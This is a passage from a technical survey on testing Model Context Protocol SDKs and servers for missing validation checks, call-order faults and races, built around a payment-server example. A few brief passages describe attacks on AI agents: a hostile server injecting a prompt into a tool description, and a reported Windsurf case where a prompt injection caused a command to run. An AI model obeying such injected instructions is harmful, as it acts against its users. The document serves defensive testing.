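Sun and colleagues ran the official suite and the Yaw suite on reference servers built with the official Python and TypeScript SDKs. In the official suite, each SDK passed all 42 applicable checks across 30 scenarios. In the Yaw suite, the Python SDK passed all 19 required checks and received an overall grade of 96, while the TypeScript SDK passed all 20 and received a 94. Using their own tool, MCPGuard, they then confirmed 13 missing checks in the same version of the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, none of which either suite had exposed.

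The suites mostly send correct messages and check that the server handles them properly. A server with no validation could pass many such tests. The 42 passes are therefore good evidence that ordinary sessions work, but little evidence of how the SDKs handle bad input.

### How MCPGuard finds missing checks

Sun and colleagues define a conformance gap as a rule that the specification declares and the SDK does not enforce. Write C_s for the rules in MCP's machine-readable schema, C_b for the rules in its prose, and V for the rules that the SDK enforces. Then:

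Gap = (C_s \ V) ∪ (C_b \ V)

The backslash means "without" and ∪ joins the two sets. The first set contains structural gaps, each of which lets through at least one message that the schema rejects. The second contains behavioural gaps, each of which permits a sequence of messages that the prose forbids, even if each message is valid by itself. MCPGuard has a separate track for each kind of gap because a program can compare two numeric ranges exactly but has to interpret a sentence.

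The structural track looks for required fields, fixed values, lists of allowed values, ranges, formats and lengths. It applies, for example, to the field `costPriority`, which appears in a server's request for the client to generate text with a model and indicates how much priority the server gives to low cost.

1. MCPGuard reads in the schema that `costPriority` must lie between 0 and 1.
2. It inspects the Python SDK's definition of the field and finds `float | None`, which means a number or nothing. There are no limits.
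3. Since the two do not match, it records a candidate gap.
4. It passes the value 1001.0 to the SDK's real code, which accepts it and so confirms the gap.

MCPGuard then writes a regression test that maintainers can rerun after a fix. The comparison in steps 1 to 3 uses no language model. A list of exceptions prevents false alarms when the SDK performs a check elsewhere, for instance when it validates a message's `id` as part of the envelope.

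The behavioural track collects 485 rules from the documentation by searching for keywords such as MUST. One covers elicitation, in which a server requests information from the user through the client, either with a form or by sending the user to a web address. The server must not use a mode that the client has not declared support for. MCPGuard searches the SDK for functions containing terms from the rule and gives up to 4,000 characters of code to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. It prompts the model three times to judge whether a required check is missing and keeps the candidate if most answers are yes. For this rule, the code checked that the client supported elicitation but did not check the mode.

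A short extract can mislead the model by leaving out the function that contains the check. MCPGuard therefore reopens the surrounding code in the adjudication step. When possible, it also has a language model write a small program that sets up a real session and attempts the forbidden action. One candidate seemed to show that the SDK accepted requests before the session was opened. When MCPGuard sent such a request, an outer layer of the SDK rejected it with error -32602, so the candidate was wrong.

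| Candidates confirmed | Python SDK | TypeScript SDK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 11 of 26 | 16 of 18 | 27 of 44 |
| Behavioural | 2 of 21 | 3 of 18 | 5 of 39 |

Only 13% of the behavioural candidates were confirmed, so reporting the model's judgements directly would have wasted a good deal of the maintainers' time. The exact comparison needed checking too, as more than half of its Python candidates failed. Some of the 51 discarded candidates may still be real, because MCPGuard also discards cases it cannot decide.

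Of the 27 structural gaps, 21 concern formats, mostly web addresses that the SDK treats as ordinary text. Three concern numeric ranges, and three concern required fields. A required field can become optional if it is given a default value. For example, if the payment server set a missing amount to 1 euro, the tool's code could not detect that the customer had never specified an amount.

The totals count seven gaps twice because both SDKs have them, so there are 25 distinct gaps. A differential test of the two SDKs could at best reveal the 18 that occur in only one. It would miss the other seven, since both SDKs accept the same bad input.

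The evidence for the 27 structural gaps is strong. The generated tests reproduce all of them, and Sun and colleagues say the SDKs' developers reproduced and confirmed the reported findings. For the five behavioural gaps, the researchers relied on a review of the source code, with live tests where available. The number of gaps MCPGuard missed is unknown. It found no relevant code for 28% of the prose rules in Python and 30% in TypeScript, and it gave no verdict on those rules.

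The results apply to the 2025-11-25 revision. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that all four main SDKs supported the July 2026 revision by the end of its first day. Newer versions may have closed some gaps and opened others.

### Faults that the test client hides

A client built on the same SDK as the server is convenient for testing, but it can reject an invalid call before the server receives it. Suppose a tester asks the client to send a payment of minus 40 euros. The client finds the amount invalid and raises an error without sending the call. The tester mistakes this error for a refusal by the server and records a pass, although the server may have no check of its own.

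An SDK can be stricter about what it sends than about what it accepts, so the client can block a bad call even when it shares a library with the server. Sun and colleagues avoid this by sending raw JSON-RPC messages from a program that does not use the SDK. They label results separately when the client blocked the call, since these provide no evidence about the server. A tester who has to use an ordinary client should at least check the server's log to confirm that the bad call arrived.

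Sun and colleagues also used a raw client to test whether gaps in the TypeScript SDK reached real services. They probed 32 public MCP servers from providers that included Adobe, Google and Microsoft. While opening a session, the client sent malformed values for its website and the address of its icon. All 32 servers accepted both.

A third probe reached further into the application by requesting a resource, such as a document, with a malformed identifier. Eleven servers did not offer this function. Of the 21 that did, 15 rejected the identifier, five looked for the resource and reported it missing, and one accepted the request. Many developers had evidently added their own checks, or used code that included them, at the point where the value mattered. None had done so for the client's website, perhaps because few servers use it.

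That difference also explains why a missing check is not always exploitable. If a server stores the client's website and never opens or displays it, a malformed address does no harm. If an administrator's dashboard turned the address into a link, an attacker could choose where the link leads. Even then, the missing check is only part of the problem. An address that begins with `javascript:` can run code in some carelessly written web pages, but a server with perfect format validation would accept it because it is a valid URI, the general format for such addresses.

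Similarly, a client that ignores `costPriority` is unaffected when a server sends 1001, but one that multiplies the value by each model's price might always choose the cheapest model. To show that a gap is a vulnerability, the tester has to trace the value to the code that uses it and identify what an attacker gains there.

### Optional rules that SDKs omit

MCPGuard's behavioural track concentrates on mandatory rules, but much of the specification is conditional or recommended. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) counted 275 clauses in a mid-2025 revision. Only 59 (21.5%) use MUST without any condition. Another 78 use MUST for particular situations, such as servers that communicate over HTTP, and 138 use SHOULD, MAY or similar words. Yang and colleagues class the last two groups as optional and argue that SDK developers leave out many of these rules and that attackers can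 exploit the omissions.

To find the omissions, they convert the code of all ten official SDKs into a common form that lists each function and the conditions under which other code calls it. For each clause, a language model generates search terms, reads the matching code and decides whether the SDK implements the rule. If its confidence is low, it searches again with new terms and, as a last resort, searches the whole SDK.

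One clause recommends that a server notify its clients when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK sends the notification when a developer updates a tool. The Python SDK has a function to send it, but adding a tool doesn't call that function.

The analysis flagged 1,270 omissions across 2,750 combinations of clause and SDK, ranging from 80 in the Go SDK to 211 in the PHP SDK. For each SDK, human experts checked 20 flagged clauses and 20 unflagged ones. They agreed with 86% of the flags overall, but with only 13 of the 20 for Python. The analysis cost about $542 in model fees.

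Yang and colleagues' figures show that the ten SDKs omitted unconditional requirements about as often as optional ones. Together, the SDKs omitted 275 of a possible 590 unconditional requirements (47%) and 995 of 2,160 optional ones (46%). Most omissions concern optional clauses because most clauses are optional, so the figures do not support Yang and colleagues' view that the optional wording is the main cause. Some clauses may also be outside an SDK's control. For example, a library cannot by itself ensure that an application asks the user to confirm a payment.

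A second pipeline, also based on a language model, classified each reported omission by whether an attacker could exploit it to gain control over a message's content, timing, or both. It classified 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable, which makes it almost useless as a filter. If the experts' sample is representative, about 178 of the reported omissions do not exist, and the pipeline must have classified more than 170 of these as exploitable.

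The attacks vary in plausibility. In one, a hostile server adds a prompt injection to a tool's description and the client receives no notification of the change. Implementing the notification clause in the SDK would not stop this attack, because an attacker who controls the server can suppress the notification. Limits on ping messages, which check that a connection is alive, are also missing, but a hostile sender can ignore any limit built into its own software.

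A third case is more convincing because the check was missing from the victim's client. The Python SDK checked that an access token existed and had not expired, but not that it came from the right issuer, so the client could send one server's token to another. Maintainers gave this report their highest priority label.

Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports, of which maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five a high priority. Most were public and described a missing feature without explaining how to exploit it. The maintainers therefore confirmed that the rules were missing, but usually not that an attack would work. They also invited the researchers to contribute to the official conformance tests and asked for runnable tests that demonstrate each failure.

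### When an error arrives after the damage

All the oracles described so far evaluate the reply, and most treat an error as a refusal. An April 2026 dispute over how MCP starts local servers shows that this assumption is unsafe.

To use a local server over standard input and output (stdio), a client must first start it with a command and arguments from the client's configuration. The security company OX Security objected that the client will run any command it finds there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* dates the company's report to 15 April.

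OX Security's researchers tested GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they entered an ordinary operating-system command in place of one that starts a server. They described the result: "The error was returned to the user; the command ran anyway."

The client started the process, tried to open an MCP session with it and received no valid reply. It then reported that the server had failed to start, which was accurate but omitted that the operating system had already run the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* traces the execution to the launch code in the official SDKs, which passes the configured command directly to the operating system.

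OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical vulnerability and reports that the company ran commands on six live platforms. It estimates that more than 7,000 servers are publicly accessible and up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable. The 150 million downloads in the title measure how widely the SDKs are used, not how many installations let a stranger choose the command. OX Security also sells a product that detects the problem, so it has an interest in a large estimate.

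Anthropic and LangChain, which maintains the adapter that GPT Researcher used, both told OX Security that this was expected behaviour. Anthropic told ITPro, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. According to OX Security, Anthropic also considers developers responsible for making sure that commands are safe. Anthropic later updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio.

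Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes the same position. A malicious local server can already run any code, because somebody chose to start it, and the SDK is not meant to protect the client from it. The security company Cantina points out that, under the specification, the client launches the server as a subprocess.

Anthropic's reply fits a desktop application in which the owner approves each new server. It fits GPT Researcher less well, because the person who enters the command may be a stranger to whoever runs the machine. It also does not cover the attack that OX Security reports on Windsurf, a code editor, in which a prompt injection caused a command to run without any action by the user.

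As a remedy, OX Security suggests that the SDKs run only commands on an approved list, but the list would have to cover the arguments as well as the program. OX Security itself found a way around such a list in another product, Upsonic, through the arguments of npx and npm, two approved programs that can download and run other code.

A conformance test cannot settle the dispute, because the client does what the specification describes. If the design is unsafe, even the strongest oracle will pass every implementation that follows it, and so will a test that looks only for an error.

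Testers can detect the effect by checking more than the reply. In an isolated copy of the system, they can configure a harmless command that creates an empty file and check whether the file exists after the error. For the payment server, they can read the payment records and the bank's test account after every refusal. If `confirm_payment` sends the money and then fails while writing its log, the customer receives an error even though the supplier has been paid 50 euros.

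## Testing calls sent in the wrong order

A server can reject every malformed payment call and still confirm a payment that nobody created. To find such a fault, a tester has to send several calls and needs a description of the call sequences the server should accept. One such description is a protocol state machine, which lists the possible states of an exchange, the messages allowed in each state, and the state each message leads to.

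A test of call order has to send valid calls before it sends one out of order. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a fuzzer cannot test the deeper parts of a protocol until its earlier messages have met the protocol's constraints. For example, if the payment server refuses all calls outside a session, a confirmation sent without a session never reaches the code that looks up payments.

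### The states of an MCP session

Under the 2025-11-25 revision, a session moves through five states:

1. The connection is open but silent. The client sends `initialize` with the protocol version it wants and its capabilities, meaning the optional features it supports.
2. The client waits for the server's reply, which gives the version and the server's own capabilities.
3. The server waits for `notifications/initialized`, by which the client signals that it is ready.
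4. Normal operation begins, and the client can list and call tools.
5. The session is closed.

MCP has no message for closing a session. Over standard input and output, the client closes the server's input, waits for the process to exit and kills it if it doesn't. Over HTTP, the client closes the connections.

Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) gives some of the rules on order more force than others:

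| Rule | Keyword |
|---|---|
| Initialization is the first interaction between client and server | MUST |
| The client sends `initialized` after a successful initialization | MUST |
| Both sides use only the capabilities they have negotiated | MUST |
| Before the reply to `initialize`, the client sends no requests except pings | SHOULD |
| Before `initialized`, the server sends no requests except pings and logging | SHOULD |

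These keywords help determine whether a tolerant server has failed a test. If a client sends `initialize` and then `tools/list` without waiting for the reply, it has ignored a recommendation, but a server that returns the list has broken no rule, because no rule covers how to treat an early request. The case against the server is stronger if the client never sends `initialize`, since the first rule applies to the whole interaction and not just to the client. Sun and colleagues found that an official SDK returns error -32602 when it rejects a request sent before the session is open, but the lifecycle rules do not require that code.

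The specification is inconsistent about unsupported versions. If a client requests a version the server does not support, the server must reply with one it does support. But the example initialization error on the same page shows the server rejecting such a request with error -32602, so a fair test has to accept either reply.

Clients need order tests too, because servers can also send requests, such as asking the user to fill in a form. The 2025-11-25 revision of the Model Context Protocol only recommends that such requests be tied to a request from the client. The protocol's proposal *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* would make this mandatory. A test could then report a violation if a form appeared when the user had asked for nothing.

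Patodiya (2026) notes in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* that the July 2026 revision removes initialization. But the older revision is still in use. Three of the four agent frameworks in Patodiya's study required a version of the Python SDK below 2, and the version installed for the tests, 1.29.1, supported no revision newer than 2025-11-25. The payment tools also have their own call order under either revision.

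### Three valid orders out of 120

Consider a short session in which the client sends five messages once each: `initialize`, `initialized`, `tools/list`, `create_payment` and `confirm_payment`. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to order them. Suppose that `initialized` must follow `initialize`, that every operation must follow `initialized`, and that confirmation must follow creation. The first two positions are then fixed. The three operations have six possible orders, and creation precedes confirmation in half of them:

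- `tools/list`, `create_payment`, `confirm_payment`
- `create_payment`, `tools/list`, `confirm_payment`
- `create_payment`, `confirm_payment`, `tools/list`

So three of the 120 orders are valid. But the second assumption is stricter than the explicit rules on requests, under which the client should wait for the server's reply. Those rules don't cover the gap between that reply and `initialized`. If operations are allowed in that gap, `initialize` still comes first, but the other four messages can come in any of 24 orders, and the 12 that put creation before confirmation are valid. One could object that `initialized` is part of the initialization phase, which must come first. The tester has to decide whether to count the nine additional orders as valid before running the test, and should not report a server as faulty merely because its developers chose the other reading.

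In 60 of the 120 orders, confirmation comes before creation, so the tester has to supply a `payment_id` that the server has not issued in this session. An invented ID tests whether the server looks up the payment, and the ID of a completed payment tests whether it also checks the payment's status.

Real clients repeat messages and leave some out. With five kinds of message and repetition allowed, there are 3,905 sequences of up to five messages and 9,765,625 sequences of exactly ten. Testers therefore usually start from a valid sequence and change it.

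### Eight changes to a valid sequence

The changes below cover the common mistakes. The last column gives a sensible response from the payment server.

| Change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | The client skips `initialize` and calls `create_payment` | An error, and no payment on record |
| Swap | `confirm_payment` comes before `create_payment` | A tool error, and no money leaves |
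| Repeat | The client confirms the same payment twice | The second reply says the payment has already gone through; the bank pays once |
| Replay | A tester sends yesterday's recorded session again | The server refuses the old `payment_id`; the newly created payment stays unconfirmed |
| Send early | `tools/list` arrives before the reply to `initialize` | An error or the list; the session then opens normally |
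| Send after close | A request to confirm a payment arrives over HTTP for a closed session | An error, and no money leaves |
| Answer a request never made | The client sends a `result` with an `id` that the server never used | No reply; the server discards the message and stays available |
| Cancel after completion | The client cancels `confirm_payment` after the server has replied | No reply; the payment stays on record as sent |

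Most of these responses follow from the meaning of a payment rather than from MCP's rules, so the tool's owner should approve them before testers use them as an oracle. The response to a late cancellation is easy to get wrong. MCP recommends that a client whose request has timed out send a cancellation and stop waiting. The server may have paid the supplier by then, and if it marks the payment as cancelled, its records will no longer match the bank's.

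A program can apply the first three changes mechanically. The five-message sequence allows five drops, ten swaps of two messages and five immediate repeats, for a total of 20 tests. But five of these leave the sequence valid: the client can omit or repeat `tools/list`, leave a payment unconfirmed, create two payments, or create the payment before listing the tools. Tests that expect an error from every altered sequence would report five false failures.

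As with malformed calls, the tester should follow each sequence with a normal payment, this time from the same client, in a new session if the test closed the old one. The server may have correctly refused an early confirmation but still marked the next payment as confirmed.

### Calls that overlap

A client does not have to wait for one reply before sending the next request, so calls can overlap as well as arrive in the wrong order. Suppose an agent sends two `confirm_payment` calls for the same payment at almost the same moment. For each call, the server takes three steps:

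1. It checks that the payment has not gone through.
2. It tells the bank to pay.
3. It marks the payment as sent.

If the second call's check happens before the first call's mark, both calls pass the check and the bank pays twice. This is a race, a fault that depends on timing. Each call has three steps, so the two calls can interleave in 20 ways. The bank pays once in the two where one call finishes before the other starts, and in the other 18 it pays the supplier 100 euros.

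In practice the proportion of double payments is much lower than 18 in 20 because most calls don't overlap, so the fault is hard to find by chance. A tester can release many pairs of calls at the same time, or add a pause between steps 1 and 3 in a test copy of the server. The pause makes the failure repeatable, so a developer can study it and confirm the fix. The usual fix is to check the payment and mark it as "being sent" in a single database operation before contacting the bank, so that the second call stops when it reads the mark.

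Both calls may correctly return success, so the tester cannot use the replies as the oracle and has to count the money that left the bank's test account. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues say that developers may have to redesign a protocol fuzzer's input generator, feedback and oracle to test properties such as timing and concurrency.

Clients can have races too. A test server can check for them by answering the second request before the first. If the client matches replies to requests by order of arrival rather than by `id`, it may confirm a 400-euro payment instead of a 50-euro one.

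### How fuzzers discover states

All these tests assume that the tester knows the state machine. If no description of it exists, the tester can write one. *EVSEFuzz* reads text files that list the messages leading to a state, such as a login. It sends those messages first, then something unexpected, perhaps a request when the other side is waiting for a response. All four bugs it lists came from malformed messages, so they are not evidence that its order tests work.

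Other fuzzers try to discover the states themselves. Coverage guidance, which keeps inputs that reach new code, is not enough for this. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) explains why with the web server H2O. An HTTP/2 request has a header frame before any data frames. If a fuzzer sends the data frame first, H2O runs its data handler, which cannot process the frame, and then its header handler. Both handlers now count as covered, so the fuzzer may discard a later sequence that runs them in the right order, even if a small change to that sequence would reach untested code. The payment server has the same problem, since `confirm_payment` runs its lookup code even when the payment doesn't exist.

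Fuzzers for stateful protocols record which states they have reached as well as which code they have run. AFLNet, published in 2020, infers the state from the server's response codes. It treats a recorded session as a list of messages and corrupts, drops or inserts whole messages. *InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) describes AFLNet as the first protocol fuzzer guided by both code and state coverage, and as the basis for much of the later work.

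Response codes don't always show what state a server is in. Natella (2021) notes in *STATEAFL* that an HTTP server may return 200 both for a request that only reads data and for one that changes it, and that TLS, which encrypts web traffic, has no such codes. MCP would be just as difficult for AFLNet, because creating and confirming a payment both produce a `result`, and a declined payment can arrive with an HTTP success code. The tester would have to write a parser that combines the tool's name, the `isError` flag and perhaps some of the text into a more informative code.

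StateAFL, Natella's own fuzzer, inspects the server's memory instead. After each request and reply, it takes a snapshot of the data that outlast a single exchange, such as whether the client has logged in. It then labels the snapshot with a hash designed to give similar contents the same value. Natella ran it on 13 network servers without adapting it to their protocols, and it matched or exceeded the code coverage and bug detection of fuzzers that needed such adaptation. It requires the server's source code, and it would miss much of the state of a payment server that keeps its payments in an external database.

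Ba and colleagues examined the 50 most widely used open-source protocol implementations and found that all of them store the current state in variables with named values such as `INIT` or `READY`. In 44 of them, these variables have an enumerated type, which limits a variable to a fixed list of names. Their fuzzer, SGFuzz, finds such variables in the source code, records each change of value as a branch in a tree, and keeps any input that adds a new branch. It also picks up variables unrelated to order. In H2O, only 22 of the 43 enumerated variables held protocol states, and the rest held error codes or settings.

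SGFuzz found 12 new bugs in widely used programs, and eight of those bugs received CVE numbers. It exposed known order-dependent bugs about twice as fast as libFuzzer, the fuzzer it extends, and more than 155 times as fast as AFLNet. A payment server might well store a status such as `created` or `sent` in the same way, but SGFuzz searches C and C++ code, and many MCP servers are written in Python or TypeScript.

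Active automata learning needs no access to the code. The learner sends many short sequences of calls, resets the server between them and compares the replies. It treats two histories as the same state if every continuation it has tried gets the same replies. For example, listing the tools after creating a payment doesn't change later replies, so the learner merges the histories with and without the listing. It keeps a history in which the payment was also confirmed separate, because the server will refuse a second confirmation. The learner then builds a state machine and tests it with further sequences. If the server's reply differs from the prediction, the learner splits a state and continues.

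De Ruiter and Poll used this method on TLS implementations in 2015 and found new security flaws in three of them. Natella notes that it works only with a fairly small set of message types, may fail to settle on a state machine, and needs a hand-written program to translate between abstract messages and real ones. The payment server adds another difficulty because each new payment creates another state, so the tester would have to restrict the learner to one or two payments at a time.

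Once a tester has a state machine, other tools can search it for known mistakes. *SMBugFinder* (2024) takes a model of an implementation and a catalogue of bug patterns, each itself a small state machine. It generates sequences that should trigger each bug and can run them on the real program to check whether they do. For the payment server, one pattern might describe any path that ends with money sent but contains no successful `create_payment`.

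### A 2026 comparison

Newer methods do not always outperform a simple one. InterceptFuzz, which Siroš and colleagues designed for protocols that run inside a single program, records normal traffic and arranges it as a tree. To test a state, it replays the recorded messages that lead to that state and then sends one altered message. It can also change the number that selects the state, so a message recorded at one point may arrive at another.

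Siroš and colleagues compared InterceptFuzz with a version of AFLNet and with Concat, which treats a whole session as one input and splits it into messages at a marker. They tested the three tools on OpenThread, which implements a wireless protocol for home devices, and on the Wi-Fi and mobile-network parts of a network simulator. InterceptFuzz covered significantly more code than the other two on OpenThread and Wi-Fi. Concat covered more than AFLNet in every run on those two targets. On OpenThread, Concat also found the same kinds of crash as InterceptFuzz, although some in fewer runs.

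AFLNet was at a disadvantage because these protocols have no response codes. Siroš and colleagues followed its developers' advice and wrote a parser that used the type of each response instead. The result is still relevant to MCP, where a tester would face the same problem, and suggests trying a simple sequence fuzzer first and adopting a more elaborate one only if it reaches more states.

The comparison also depended on targets that behave identically each time. If a payment server issues a random `payment_id` on every run, a recorded session fails on replay because the confirmation contains the old ID. The tester can fix the server's random seed in a test copy, or use a fuzzer that takes the new ID from the server's reply.

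### Finding the call that supplies a value

RESTler, a fuzzer that Microsoft researchers built for web services, takes the second approach. It reads a service's OpenAPI description and looks for a value that one operation returns and another requires. It calls the first operation the producer and the second the consumer. For the payment server, the reasoning would go like this:

1. `create_payment` returns a field named `payment_id`, and `confirm_payment` requires a field of the same name and type.
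2. The fuzzer infers that `create_payment` is the producer and `confirm_payment` the consumer.
3. It sends `create_payment` and reads `pay_7Q2M` from the reply.
4. It inserts that value into `confirm_payment`.
5. If the sequence succeeds, the fuzzer keeps it and tries adding a further call.

RESTler builds longer sequences from shorter ones that work and avoids many calls that would fail for lack of a valid id. Knowing which call produces the id that another call needs also helps a tester create bad sequences, because the easiest way to break the order is to make the second call without the first.

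The method would need some adaptation for MCP. RESTler needs a description of what each operation returns, but an `outputSchema` is optional in MCP. Without one, the fuzzer receives only text such as `payment_id: pay_7Q2M` and has to infer which part is the handle. Matching fields by name can also fail. If both a customer and a payment have a field called `id`, the fuzzer may pass a customer number to `confirm_payment`. The server will probably reject the call, and the fuzzer might then wrongly treat confirmation as an operation that never works.

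RESTler also relies mainly on HTTP 500 errors to detect bugs. For MCP, it would need to inspect the `isError` flag and the payment records as well.

### Sequence tests for MCP

Few order tests for MCP have been published. The open-source tool mcp-statecheck is the closest to a sequence fuzzer. According to Patodiya, it generates sequences of messages, compares the resulting traffic between implementations, shrinks failing sequences and replays them. This is a form of differential testing that compares whole conversations instead of single replies.

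The tool normalises two conversations before comparing them, since values such as identifiers can differ without indicating a fault. If one server returns `pay_7Q2M` and another `pay_K310`, a tester would replace both with a placeholder. But a tool that replaces every identifier with the same placeholder cannot check whether a server confirmed the right payment. Shrinking might reduce a 40-message sequence to `create_payment` followed by two confirmations.

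It is unknown whether mcp-statecheck finds real faults. Patodiya read its documentation but did not run it, and reports no results. Like any differential test, the tool would also miss a second confirmation that both servers allow.

### From written rules to replayed traces

Zheng and Zhang (2026) start from the specification in *AgentRFC*. Their system, AgentConform, uses TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and the steps between them. The tester adds an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. A program called TLC then explores all the states that the TLA+ model can reach within set limits. If a state breaks the invariant, TLC returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to that state.

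The race between two confirmations shows what this can do. The invariant might be that the bank pays each payment at most once:

paid(p) ≤ 1 for every payment p

Given a model of the three-step server, TLC would find a counterexample with four steps after the payment is created, in which both calls check the payment and then both tell the bank to pay. It would find this no matter how rarely the timing occurred in practice.

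AgentConform applies the method to agent protocols as follows:

1. It extracts rules from a protocol's documents and keeps the keyword of each, such as MUST or SHOULD. For MCP, this gave 37 rules from eight documents.
2. With human help, it converts the rules into structured records that state who acts, under what conditions and what changes. Steps by an attacker are kept apart from normal ones.
3. It compiles the records into a TLA+ model.
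4. TLC checks each invariant separately, so that the first violation doesn't hide the rest.
5. An adapter translates each counterexample into calls to a real SDK, and AgentConform checks whether the violation occurs there too.

The last step matters because a counterexample may come from a mistake in the model. AgentConform has one category for such cases and another for ambiguous rules.

One of its invariants concerns what happens when a session closes:

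session_state[s] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[s] = "REVOKED"

The arrow means "implies", so a closed session must not leave a valid login behind. A follow-up study, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the MCP counterexample, in which a session opens and closes but the credential remains valid. No attacker is involved, and tests on the SDK confirmed the behaviour.

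This may not be a fault. MCP does not require revocation at that point and only recommends limits on how long a credential lasts, so Zheng and colleagues classify the finding as a gap in recommended practice. A user may also rely on one login for several sessions, and revoking the credential when the first session closes would interrupt the others.

AgentRFC checked five agent protocols against 11 security principles and found 33 violations in models of the protocols. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on SDKs and reference servers, but withheld the specific findings until the developers had time to respond. The follow-up study used a revised set of 11 checks and found 35 failures among 55 combinations of protocol and check. Implementation tests confirmed 12 of these failures, while the other 23 were found only in the specification or its model. Of the remaining 20 combinations, 10 passed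 and 10 involved checks that did not apply or that the researchers did not run.

These studies contain little about message order. Only one of the 11 checks deals with the session lifecycle. MCP failed it in the model, but the SDK tests did not confirm the failure, and Zheng and colleagues explain that the HTTP layer compensated. The rule they cite for this check requires servers to reject unauthorised requests, not requests sent before `initialize`.

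The model may also contain errors. Zheng and Zhang report that MCP's standard-input transport does not specify where one message ends and the next begins, but the transport separates messages with line breaks. They also list `shutdown` among the calls their MCP adapter makes, but the 2025-11-25 revision of MCP has no such message. They acknowledge that the extraction depends on human interpretation and that their results apply to particular versions of the protocols.

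The models are also small, with two or three agents and two capabilities in AgentRFC and at most 12 operations in the follow-up. A pass therefore means only that TLC found no violation within those limits. Because the rules come from the protocol's specification, neither study can test whether `confirm_payment` follows `create_payment`, a rule that the payment server's owner has to write.

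## Order without a session: handles, retries and long-running tasks

The 2026-07-28 revision of MCP has no session to open or close. As Model Context Protocol announced, it drops the `initialize` exchange and the `Mcp-Session-Id` header, which tied later HTTP requests to the same session. Any running copy of a server can therefore handle any request. Several other mechanisms changed as a result:

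| Under 2025-11-25 | Under 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|
| `initialize` settles the version and capabilities once | Every request carries the client's version and capabilities in `_meta`; the client can ask for the server's with `server/discover` |
| A server can store data for each session | A tool returns a handle, and the client passes it back as an ordinary argument |
| A server can send the client a question while a call is open | The server returns the question as a result, and the client repeats the call with the answer |
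| A client can resume a broken response stream | The client has to send a new request |
| Tasks are an experimental part of the protocol | Tasks are an extension, and the client polls for their status |

Sessions were unreliable for storing data because their length depended on the client. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until exit. A payment stored in the session could therefore disappear before the agent confirmed it, or be shared by every conversation in the application.

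### Which order errors disappear

In the five-message example from the previous section, removing `initialize` and `initialized` leaves three messages and six possible orders. Three are valid, and the other three confirm the payment before creating it, which breaks a rule of the payment tool, not of MCP.

A client can no longer skip the handshake or call a tool after its session has closed. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced with the release candidate in May that the rule against unprompted forms had changed from a recommendation to a requirement.

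The remaining errors are difficult for a general conformance suite to detect because MCP has no special type for handles. In the protocol, `pay_7Q2M` is just a string in one tool's result and another tool's arguments. If a suite calls `confirm_payment` twice with this handle and gets a success both times, the server may have paid twice, or it may have paid once and repeated its first answer. The suite has no rule that a payment may go through only once, and no access to the bank account. The documentation of a Go library, mcpkit's *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores*, accordingly describes handles as design guidance with "no upstream conformance suite".

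A test suite can still check the protocol's own rules, such as the rule that calling one tool does not change the list of tools. A standards proposal now needs a matching scenario in the official suite before it becomes final.

Under the new revision of MCP, the application must keep clients' data apart and decide how long to store it. Sessions used to do this, but imperfectly. Alexander cites a report that the Python SDK selected a session by its ID alone, without checking that the request came from the user who had opened it. The revision does not affect the rule that creation comes before confirmation, because that rule was never part of MCP.

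Alexander suggests that a later revision could let tools declare which result supplies which argument. A tester would then not need to match fields by name, which is RESTler's method, but would still need to be told that confirmation is allowed only once.

### Four bad handles

The payment server's owner therefore has to write the tests for `confirm_payment`:

| `payment_id` | Correct response |
|---|---|
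| Unknown | A tool error, and no money leaves |
| Expired | A tool error saying that the payment has expired, and no money leaves |
| Already used | A reply saying that the payment has already gone through; the bank pays once |
| Another customer's | A tool error, and that customer's payment stays unconfirmed |

Alexander's non-binding guidance supports two of these responses. A clear message about expiry lets the model recover by creating a new payment, and a server with logins should check both the handle and the caller's identity on every call. The test for the last row needs two customer accounts. Ideally, the server gives the same reply as for an unknown handle, so the caller does not learn that the payment exists.

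On a server without logins, anyone who has a handle can use it. Alexander therefore recommends giving handles at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. The handles in the running example would be far too short. If the four characters after `pay_` are capital letters or digits, there are 36^4 = 1,679,616 possible values, and an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second could try them all in 28 minutes.

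mcpkit's documentation contains an example of how easily a developer can omit the check for a used handle. Its sample shop has a `checkout` tool that looks up a shopping cart, deletes it and returns an order number. The code ignores whether the lookup succeeded. A second checkout with the same handle would therefore find no cart and still return a new order number, with a total of zero. The sample is only an illustration, but developers copy illustrations. A test that looked only for an error or a crash on the first checkout would pass it.

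### Retries that carry an answer

Suppose the payment server asks the customer to approve each new payment. It answers `create_payment` with a question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 6,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "approval": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Pay 50 euros to acct_204718?",
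          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "(protected string)"
  }
}
```

This reply ends request 6. The client asks the customer, then sends `create_payment` again under a new ID, with the answer in `inputResponses` and an exact copy of `requestState`. The `requestState` string contains whatever the server needs to continue, so another instance of the server can process the retry.

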